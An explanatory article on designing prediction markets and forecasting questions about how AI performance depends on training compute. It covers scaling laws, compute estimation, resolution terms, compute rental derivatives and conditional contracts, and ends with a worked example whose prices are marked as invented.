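# Using prediction markets and forecasting platforms to elicit beliefs about how AI performance depends on compute

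## Compute, performance and the three relationships a forecast can be about

A prediction market lets people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. A forecasting platform is a website that records people's predictions and scores them for accuracy. Both usually give an estimate about a single event or number, such as the chance that a party wins an election or the best score an AI system will reach on some test by December. More carefully written questions can also show what people believe about the relationship between two quantities, such as the amount of computation used to train an AI system and how well the system then performs.

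Companies build data centres partly because they expect larger training runs to produce better systems, and proposals to limit training runs rest on much the same expectation. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms have so far covered single quantities and a few conditional questions, but no known market has prices that show how well the best systems are expected to perform at each of several levels of compute. Much of the method therefore has yet to be put into practice, and anyone designing such a market first has to decide which relationship it should be about.

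### Compute and performance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10^23. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the leading ones at any given time) has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

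Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, describes two main ways. The first multiplies the time the chips ran by their maximum speed and the share of that speed that training used. The image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations a second, so if training used 30% of that speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The second counts operations from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) it trains on, counting repeats. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 either way for the best documented models and a factor of 31 for the most speculative estimates, which include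 GPT-4's. At the current rate, training compute grows by a factor of 31 in about two years.

A performance measure is any agreed number for how well a model does. Researchers who train models watch the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. The public more often hears of benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a percentage score. Percentage scores flatten as they approach 100%, so analysts often convert a score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), before relating it to compute. The evaluation organisation METR uses a third measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Plotted against compute, these measures can give differently shaped curves for the same models.

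### A scaling law, with numbers

A scaling law, or scaling relationship, is a function that gives the change in a performance measure as an input such as training compute changes. One of the best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the losses:

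$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the same team trained to test its conclusions.

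If a developer trains on ten times as much data, the third term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9, to about 52% of its original value. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. Ten times the data would nearly halve the data term but lower the total only to 1.86, a 4% reduction, because most of the loss is E. The formula does not show whether that reduction would matter to anyone using the model.

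Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is model size and D is the amount of data, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. With the best split, both penalty terms fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The fitted values make that exponent about −0.15, so ten times the compute reduces the loss above E to about 70% of its previous value.

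These numbers are less reliable than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published plot and fitted the formula again. They got β = 0.37, which means that ten times the data leaves 43% of the data term. The original estimates were off partly because of rounding and partly because, as the original team confirmed, the fitting program stopped too early. The estimated effect of compute changed less. With the new values, ten times the compute leaves about 66% of the loss above E, compared with 70% before. The next section describes a prediction market about β.

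Forecasters mostly want to know about runs larger than any so far, but a good fit to past runs does not guarantee a good forecast of larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

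### Prices and scored forecasts

The simplest contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the probability at 70% expects to profit by buying below 70 cents and selling above it. For this reason, as Chen, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020), people read the price as the traders' collective belief about how likely the event is. The price only approximates that belief, because traders with more money move it more and some traders dislike risk.

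A contract can also pay an amount that depends on a number, such as one cent for every percentage point the best system scores on some benchmark next year. A trader who expects either 60% or 80% with equal probability should value this contract at 70 cents, and a price of 70 cents then implies an expected score of 70%. A trader who is certain of 70% would pay the same, so the price doesn't show how widely the possible scores are spread. To see the spread, the operator needs several contracts, each paying $1 if the score passes a different threshold.

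Participants on a forecasting platform state a probability or a range instead of trading, and the platform scores them once the answer is known. A bad scoring formula rewards exaggeration. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is the standard example. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 0.25. If the platform instead used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would do best by reporting 1. When the forecast is a quantity, forecasters do best by reporting their mean under squared error and their median under absolute difference. The two can differ greatly when a forecaster sees a small chance of a very large result.

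### Three targets

Suppose a panel or market forecasts that ten times the compute goes with some gain in performance. That forecast could be about any of three relationships, which people often confuse.

The narrowest of the three relationships is the laboratory law, which relates compute to performance for one fixed training recipe, meaning a choice of model design, data and training method. Hoffmann and colleagues kept their recipe nearly constant and varied the scale themselves, so their curve shows what more compute does within that recipe. The curve may not hold for another recipe, as their main test illustrates. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, but scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. The main difference was how each divided its compute between model size and data. The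 paper also compares Chinchilla's score with a forecast that 73 competitive forecasters made for a 2021 exercise, which put the best score in June 2023 at 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early, with no more training compute than Gopher had used.

Commercial developers also deliberately depart from the laboratory recipe. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to serve millions of users may train a small model on far more data than the ratio suggests, because a small model costs less to run.

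The association across frontier systems is a broader target. If Y is performance and C is training compute, then E[Y | C = c] is the *conditional expectation* of performance, or "the expected value of Y given that C equals c". It can be pictured as the average score of the frontier systems whose developers used about c FLOP. Those developers chose their compute, as well as their methods, staff and data, so the average also reflects whatever tends to accompany compute of that size.

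*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate of this kind. It relates the scores of 809 language models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, which is a rise from 50% to about 69%, or from 20% to about 36%. The regression compares models from the same period and the same developer or group of developers, so it estimates something closer to the expected score given compute, date and developer than to E[Y | C = c], which ignores date and developer. The slope also doesn't isolate the effect of compute, since a developer may save its best data and methods for its biggest runs.

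The scatter around that slope is wide. With period and developer accounted for, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) had earlier fitted a single law to about 100 public models by letting each model family differ in how efficiently it turns compute into capability. When Epoch AI has little other evidence, it infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and it warns users to exclude those entries from any study relating benchmarks to compute. If they are included, the association partly reproduces the curve that generated the estimates.

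The causal effect of compute is the change in performance that would follow if somebody changed the compute without changing its causes. Expected performance under such an intervention is written E[Y | do(C = c)]. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) defines this as setting C to c from outside, which cuts the links from whatever normally determines C and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses a barometer to illustrate how observing a value differs from setting it. Someone who sees a low reading should think rain more likely, but moving the needle to "low" by hand does not affect the weather. The corresponding thought experiment for AI is to give a laboratory ten times its planned compute on a particular day while keeping its researchers, data and known methods the same.

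The date matters because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives more performance from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it in two ways, as the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise over time in the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute. Since 10^25 FLOP produced less capability in 2023 than it does now, E[Y | do(C = c)] must be defined for a specific date.

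A question about the causal effect of compute must also specify what stays fixed, because that choice can change the answer by a large factor. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the time horizon as Y = F(AC), where A is an algorithmic multiplier on training compute C. To estimate the effect of C with A fixed, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms hardly vary with size. The slope on a log-log scale was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. But laboratories also spend compute on experiments that improve the algorithms. At OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, total research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If the model is right, a lasting tenfold increase in all research compute would therefore multiply the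 time horizon by roughly ten, once the algorithms had caught up. Both figures describe causal effects. The larger one assumes that compute rather than researchers' labour limits algorithmic progress, which the three call contestable, and the smaller one comes from only two families of models.

Methods and compute may not separate as neatly as the product AC implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that form as misspecified because algorithmic progress to date has favoured large scales, with many improvements giving their full benefit only when there is a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it models, measured in logarithms, to changes whose value depends on scale. If so, some of the progress that seems to come with time actually comes with more compute. A forecaster asked to hold algorithms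 fixed could then take that to mean fixing the list of known methods or fixing the benefit they bring. The first is the more natural reading of an intervention on compute alone.

### Which decision needs which target

A developer needs the laboratory law when it has settled on a recipe and must choose the size of its next model. Hardly anyone else faces that choice, and the developer can get the law by training small models.

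An analyst who wants to predict how well a model will perform after learning that a company trained it with 10^27 FLOP needs the association between compute and performance. Large runs come from companies with strong researchers and good data, so the size of the run is also evidence of those advantages, and the forecast should use that evidence rather than correct for it. If the analyst also knows the date and the developer, the forecast should use those too. A market that prices performance conditional on observed compute gives the analyst this kind of forecast.

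An investor deciding whether to pay for more compute needs to know its causal effect on performance. Compute, methods and investment have risen together, so comparing past large and small runs may be a poor guide to what a company would gain from a larger one. The estimate with algorithms held fixed suits a single larger training run, but if the money will expand the whole research programme, the investor should also count the better algorithms that the extra experiments would produce.

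Limits on compute raise the same causal question in reverse, usually over a longer period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years developers could achieve under a fixed cap on training compute what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. A cap tight enough to restrict research experiments might slow that improvement too. Whitfill and colleagues modeled a similar scenario, with a slowdown in spending instead of a legal limit. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. They call the scenario primarily illustrative, but a regulator would want a forecast of this kind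 of delay. Estimating that delay from E[Y | C = c] requires an argument that the association matches the causal effect.

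## Choosing the measures and writing the resolution terms

Every contract needs resolution terms, the rules that set what outcome counts, who decides and on what evidence. A market about compute and performance needs a figure for each, from sources that will still be publishing when the contract ends. Both are hard to find because developers often keep their compute figures private, and recent AI systems have reached the ceiling of some performance tests within months.

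### Four tests for a contract

Empiricrafting's essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, which focuses on economic effects, sets four tests for choosing a measure. Anyone must be able to check the result (verifiability). Somebody must keep publishing the underlying figure, measured the same way, for the life of the contract (stability). No trader should be able to move the figure (robustness to gaming). Enough people must care to trade (attention).

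Resolution terms have to refer to things people can observe, such as the size of a run and a benchmark score. The essay's example of a failure is a contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double, because nobody can observe the causation. A contract on whether ten times the compute will cause a 20-point gain on a benchmark fails for the same reason.

Training compute is an unstable measure and open to gaming. The essay counts any statistic that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure as unstable, and most compute figures for closed models are based on such disclosures or on guesses made without them. The essay also prefers quantities too large for a trader to shift, such as national employment in an occupation, whereas a single company decides the size of the world's largest training run. Some of its staff know the figure in advance, and a few decide whether to announce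 it. Insider trading is already a problem on these exchanges. Semafor's *Kalshi bets on Wall Street* (2026) mentions that Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, had caught President Trump's teleprompter operator in a crackdown on insider trading. Insiders who only know the figure at least make the price more accurate when they trade, but those who can withhold the announcement can control which bets pay out.

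### Where a compute figure can come from

Only the developer knows exactly how much compute a closed model took, so the developer is the obvious source for that figure. Outsiders can rarely check it, and it may not cover what traders assume. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then train it further, for example by rewarding good answers. In January 2025, Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*, a question on a play-money prediction market, listed a related market that gave a 42% chance that some language model would use more compute in the later stage than in the first before 2026. If the resolution terms don't say whether the later stage counts, two honest readings of the same announcement could differ by a factor of two.

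When developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, question writers usually rely on Epoch AI's estimates. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters give separate probabilities that a US and a non-US organisation will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The administrators use the developer's statement if there is one and Epoch AI's estimate otherwise. They turn to experts and other research organisations only if Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates.

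Two of the smaller clauses could decide the outcome. Under the first, Epoch AI's confidence rating makes no difference. Even a speculative estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 would resolve the question as "Yes", although its factor-of-31 margin means the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^28.

The second clause voids the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened, in September 2025, had already used 10^27 FLOP. At the time, Epoch AI's highest estimate was 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. The threshold is only twice that, and even a well-documented estimate can easily be off by a factor of two, so an ordinary revision could void the question. A higher threshold would make this less likely, as would freezing the estimates for older models at their values when the question opened.

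Older questions had looser terms. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) asked for the most compute used "in training an AI experiment" by each of several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so RAND's threshold is about 11.6 million petaFLOPS-days. The word "experiment" leaves it unclear whether to count one run or a whole series. The question closed to forecasts in March 2025 and had not been resolved by that November, with its final date set for the end of 2030. A newer Metaculus question asks for the highest *estimated* computation used in large training runs. The word "estimated" helps because the question can then be resolved with a published number, even if the true figure may never be disclosed.

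Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) required an official finding by the end of 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The 32 forecasters put the probability at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, almost a year early, and lists no reason beside the result. On the same day, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the government. The revocation would explain the annulment, since it removed the most likely route to an official finding, but I am inferring this link from the dates. By September 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was five times the threshold, so a question settled on Epoch AI's figures would have resolved "Yes".

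The Manifold question on the best openly released model has a simpler error, a gap between two of its answer bands. It asked how much compute the best such model as of July 2025 would have taken, and divided the answers into bands about half an order of magnitude wide. As listed in January 2025, the bands jumped from "3 × 10^25 to 10^26", priced at 33%, to "3 × 10^26 to 10^27", at 25%. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP fell into neither, and the listed prices added up to about 99%. The bands were also too narrow for the data, because the factor-of-3 margin on even the best documented estimates spans about two of them, which would often leave the right band in doubt. Bands a full order of magnitude wide would be safer for a market on how performance varies with compute.

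### When nobody publishes a figure

Suppose a company releases a closed model in 2026, says nothing about compute, and Epoch AI publishes no estimate for it. Under the RAND terms, the administrators wait for Epoch AI. The fallback to experts doesn't apply, because Epoch AI is still publishing estimates for other models. If no estimate ever comes, the question can't resolve "Yes" based on that model, however large its training run was.

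When a question depends on a figure that companies may not disclose, the price or forecast mixes beliefs about compute with beliefs about disclosure. Suppose traders think there is an 80% chance that some company passes the compute threshold, and a 60% chance that a usable figure appears in time if one does. If a missing figure counts as "No", a contract that pays $1 for "Yes" is worth 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 cents. Refunding everyone when the figure is missing doesn't remove the problem. If usable figures appear 90% of the time when no company passes the threshold, the contract is worth 0.48/(0.48 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 73 cents, which still understates the traders' 80%.

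Missing compute figures also affect which models count in a market that links compute to performance. If the terms leave out models without a published figure, traders will be forecasting the performance of systems from relatively open developers, which may not be the best systems. Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't fill the gap because they already assume a link between compute and performance, so the terms should explicitly exclude them.

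One solution is to restrict the contract to models whose weights are public, as the Manifold question did. Anyone can then count the parameters, and the developer has to disclose only the amount of training data. But the price would reflect beliefs only about open models, and most investors and regulators want to know about frontier models. Another solution is to appoint an estimator in advance, publish the method and require a figure by a fixed date. That would at least guarantee an answer, although traders would partly be forecasting the estimator's judgment.

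### Spending and chip rental prices

Training spending is an imprecise measure of compute because the number of operations a dollar buys depends on chip rents. Spending does look easier to observe than FLOP, and Metaculus has a question on the cost of the most expensive training run. To convert dollars into operations, an analyst divides the budget by the hourly price of a chip and multiplies by the operations the chip performs in an hour. At $5 an hour, $500 million rents 100 million chip-hours. If each chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second and training uses 30% of that speed, the budget buys about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2.50 an hour, it buys twice as much. Semafor reported a price change of that size, with the hourly rent of Nvidia's Blackwell chip doubling since February. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so its spending on a run depends on how its accountants spread the purchase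 cost.

The rental price itself has attracted far more money than any question about FLOP. In June 2026 Polymarket (2026), another prediction market, announced a six-figure trade between two firms on the rent of Nvidia's H100 chip. Kalshi has published forward curves, which show expected rents at a series of future dates. One of its contracts might pay $1 if a B200 chip rents for more than $7 an hour by the end of 2026. Contracts at several price levels for one date give an expected rent for that date, and repeating this for later dates gives the curve. *Kripto türevleri yapay zeka hesaplama gücü piyasasına erken girdi*, a Turkish report on a note from analysts at the broker Bernstein, dates Kalshi's curves for the B200, H200 and A100 chips to 14 July. It puts the B200 forward price at $5.41, against a record high of $7.39, and describes trading as thin and largely speculative. The same method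 would give a compute–performance curve if it used expected scores at different levels of training compute instead of expected rents at different dates.

Established exchanges wanted to offer futures, which fix a price now for settlement later. CME Group, a large futures exchange, planned contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices. In August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such contracts in the United States, asked for public comment first. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

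Then, on 15 September, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026) reported that the government had ordered Kalshi to take the product down over national security concerns. The order reportedly came from the Commerce Department, and its outcome is unclear. Kalshi was still promoting compute contracts on 21 October, when *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026) reported the company's case for separate H100, H200 and B200 contracts.

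CME's futures were also delayed. CME had planned to start trading on 5 October, but on 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, as the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reported. A further delay of at least 60 days pushed the earliest start to 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which cites the *Financial Times*. In December Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes rental indexes, announced futures on a trading venue regulated in Cyprus, open only to professional members.

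Regulators doubt the price indexes that would settle these contracts. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market where buyers and sellers mostly agree on prices privately and the largest firms may be able to influence them. Prices also vary widely by provider, region and contract type. An exchange may list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*, the CFTC asked whether it should allow settlement on a price it cannot independently observe or verify. Anyone who settles a FLOP contract on a developer's statement faces the same question.

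The index makers sample different parts of this market. Silicon Data, CME's partner, collects about 150,000 price records a day from 50 to 100 platforms, according to the Turkish report. Semafor found that Silicon Data and its rival Ornn rely on spot prices from smaller cloud companies and can't see the biggest players' private contracts. Compute Desk says it uses verified private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. Two sound indexes could therefore give different rents for the same chip on the same day.

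Even a perfect index of chip rents would be a poor stand-in for training compute. Rents can rise because developers want to train larger models, or fall because new data centres have opened, and developers may use more compute in both cases. Companies also rent chips to run finished models, so a surge in customers can raise rents without any larger training run. An hour on a newer chip provides more operations than an hour on an older one. Rents are also market-wide prices, whereas the variable of interest is the compute used to train one particular model. A contract on rents can help convert a budget into FLOP, but it can't serve as the compute axis of a performance curve.

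### Performance measures that outlast the contract

Performance figures are easier to find, since developers like to publish good scores. But the measure may change, or models may approach its maximum score, before the contract ends. Both happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of the benchmark. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new version and then solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI.

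The correction would have been the first problem for a contract written in July 2025 on the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score at the end of 2026. If the terms had named only "FrontierMath Tier 4", traders could have argued over which version counted. Naming the original version would have settled that argument but tied the contract to faulty problems that perhaps nobody would still be running. A better clause would name the version and state in advance whether the contract switches to the successor or is refunded if the publisher withdraws or corrects that version.

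The ceiling is harder to fix through resolution terms, because it distorts the slope of performance against compute even when everyone agrees on the score. If traders expect 98% from a run of 10^26 FLOP and 99% from a run of 10^27, the prices imply a gain of one point, whether traders think the larger model will be slightly better or vastly better at mathematics. Converting to log-odds doesn't help much, since with 43 problems one extra correct answer raises the score by more than two points. A long-running contract needs a measure whose maximum is far above today's best score, though nobody can be sure how far is enough. Empiricrafting suggests contracts on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%.

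The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the day of the model's launch in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. Whether a contract with a threshold of 80% paid out would have depended on which harness counted, a detail its writer might not have thought to specify. To be verifiable, the terms therefore need to name both the benchmark and the harness, and preferably limit the cost of each attempt.

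Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be reliably measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". That lower bound can settle a contract on whether a model reaches 12 hours, but not one on whether it reaches 40 hours or one that pays in proportion to the horizon. Published values can also be revised. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20%, enough to take a model from 11 hours to just under 9. Contract terms should therefore specify the date on which the horizon will be read and how to treat a lower bound.

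Leaderboards avoid a fixed ceiling by comparing models with one another. Solflare's *AI capability growth this year* lists contracts on whether any model will reach a given score on the LM Arena leaderboard before 2027. Visitors to LM Arena see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In February 2026 the contract prices implied a 99% chance of reaching 1500, 79% of reaching 1550 and 43% of reaching 1600. The last two prices imply a 36% chance that the best score ends up between 1550 and 1600. If that probability is evenly spread, the median is roughly 1590.

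To prevent the most likely dispute, the rules also specify the ranking without "style control", an adjustment for length and formatting. But the rating is relative. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against the other model, and the absolute number depends on how the operator anchors the scale. Voters may also favor charm over ability, so a developer can tune a model to please them without spending more compute.

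An index built from many benchmarks is less exposed to the failure of any one of them, but new data can change its old values. OpenAI's o1 model scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and 142.7 in a later one. The change is trivial for research, but it would change the outcome of a contract with a threshold of 142.5. To avoid this problem, a contract can settle on the first published value, or its payout can change gradually with the score so that a small revision has little effect.

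### A contract on the scaling law itself

An operator can ask about a parameter of the curve relating compute to performance instead of choosing a measure of each. Matthew Barnett's Manifold market *If the experiment in the Chinchilla paper is repeated* is about β, the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula, originally estimated at 0.28. It resolves YES if the first credible replication before 2026 gives a best estimate above 0.32, and N/A if nobody has repeated the experiment by then. The replication's training data must come broadly from the internet, and Barnett reserved the right to judge whether that data was similar enough to the original and whether the replication was credible.

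The market stood at 66% while it was open, with six traders and a trading volume of 134 units of Manifold's play money. With so little trading, the price may reflect little more than the last trader's opinion. The market therefore fails the essay's attention test, and Barnett's resolution terms are more instructive than its price.

Barnett wanted to know whether machine learning would become more efficient in its use of data. The 2024 re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with β = 0.37, was comfortably above the threshold, but it reused the original data. One sentence in the terms requires a fit to "new data", which rules out the re-fit, but a later sentence requires only a fit to "the relevant data", which might allow it. The first reading is better, because a second analysis of the same models can't show that newer models learn more efficiently. Under that reading, the market would resolve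 N/A unless another team produced a fit to new data. If Barnett had accepted the re-fit as the first credible replication, the market would have resolved "Yes" without any change in machine learning.

The re-fit also shows that the threshold was too close to the original estimate. Correcting the analysis moved β by 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 gap between the original 0.28 and the 0.32 needed for a "Yes". A replication could have passed the threshold because its team fitted the formula properly, because its models learned more efficiently, or both. Better terms would have required the same fitting method for old and new data and based the payout on the difference between the two exponents.

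Even a well-written version would have provided little information about the effect of compute. If β rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and the other exponent stayed the same, a tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss above its floor to about 68% of its previous value, instead of about 70%. A trader could therefore be certain of a "Yes" and barely change their forecast for a larger run. The contract also concerns the laboratory scaling law for the replicating team's recipe, so forecasters would need a further step to connect the answer to the scores of frontier systems. A contract that pays on those scores directly, given the compute used to achieve them, avoids that step.

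## Writing conditional contracts that trace a curve

A set of conditional contracts can trace a curve, with each price giving the expected performance of AI systems at a different level of training compute. A conditional contract pays according to some outcome if a stated condition holds, and refunds the purchase price if it doesn't. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed using such contracts to compare government policies. Traders would buy assets that pay in proportion to a measure of national welfare, and the exchange would call off any trade whose condition, such as the adoption of a policy, was not met. For AI, the condition is an amount of compute and the payout depends on performance.

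### Why the refund works

Suppose a contract pays Y dollars, where Y is some measure of performance, on condition B, that the largest training run falls in a certain range. A trader buys it for q dollars. If B holds, the trader gains Y − q. If B fails, the trader gets the q dollars back and gains nothing. The expected gain is

$$P(B)\times(E[Y\mid B]-q)+(1-P(B))\times 0$$

This is zero when q = E[Y | B], the expected performance given that B holds. Traders want to buy below that price and sell above it, so the fair price is the conditional expectation.

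The probability of B changes a trader's expected profit, but not the price at which buying becomes worthwhile. Two traders can therefore agree on the price even if one thinks such a large run is almost certain and the other thinks it unlikely. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) makes the same point about an election. A trader pricing a party's chances if its candidate withdraws needs no view on whether the candidate will withdraw.

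The post also shows how analysts can estimate such a number when no conditional contract exists. After a scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of Maine's Democratic primary rose from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by 0.87, the rise in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that his departure would improve the party's chances by about 10 points. The calculation assumes that the scandal affected those chances only by making him likely to leave. A similar assumption would rarely hold for news about a planned training run, since an announcement of more compute often comes with news about methods or staff.

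### Joint contracts

A joint contract pays Y if B holds and nothing otherwise, with no refund. Its fair price is P(B) × E[Y | B]. A contract that pays $1 if B holds is worth P(B). Dividing the first price by the second gives E[Y | B], which is also the price of the refunded contract.

Traders can profit if the two methods give different prices. If the joint contract costs J and the simple contract costs p, a trader can buy one joint contract and sell J/p simple contracts at no net cost. The trader then receives Y and pays out J/p dollars if B holds, and no money changes hands if it doesn't. Buying the refunded contract for J/p has the same result. If the refunded contract trades below J/p, a trader can therefore buy it, sell one joint contract and buy J/p simple contracts, making a profit if B holds and breaking even if it doesn't.

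Hanson's slide deck *Conditional Markets* illustrates joint contracts by splitting $1 into four assets, one for each combination of war or no war and troops moving or staying. Exactly one of the four will pay $1, so an exchange can sell the full set for $1 without risk. The prices then give the probability of war if the troops move and the probability if they stay.

Conditional markets with a numerical outcome have existed for thirty years. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets ran markets on who would win the Republican presidential nomination and on each party's vote share given the nominee (Berg and Rietz, 2003, *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*). A compute market would have the same structure, with ranges of compute in place of nominees. Unlike nominees, the ranges are ordered and have measurable distances between them, so their prices can give a slope.

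### An invented example

Suppose an exchange lists contracts on the size of the largest training run that any developer has completed by a fixed date. It divides the possible sizes into three bands, each covering a factor of ten. Y is the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon, in hours, that any model has reached by that date. A horizon of 16 hours gives Y = 4, and each doubling adds 1. All the prices are invented.

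| Largest run (FLOP) | Midpoint | Price of $1 if the run is in this band | Price of the joint contract paying Y | Expected Y in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^26.5 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 4 |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 10^27.5 | $0.50 | $2.50 | 5 |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 10^28.5 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 6 |

The joint contracts for the top and bottom bands both cost $1.20. Dividing that price by $0.20 gives an expected Y of 6 for the top band, and dividing it by $0.30 gives 4 for the bottom band. Expected Y rises by 1 from each band to the next, so the implied slope is one doubling of the time horizon per tenfold increase in compute. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe this kind of result as the market's belief about a regression coefficient. It shows how traders expect performance and compute to vary together, which may differ from the effect of extra compute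 alone.

The three joint prices add up to $4.90. If the bands cover every possible outcome, a contract that pays Y regardless of compute should cost the same. If it cost $5.20, a trader could sell it, buy the three joint contracts and keep the 30 cents.

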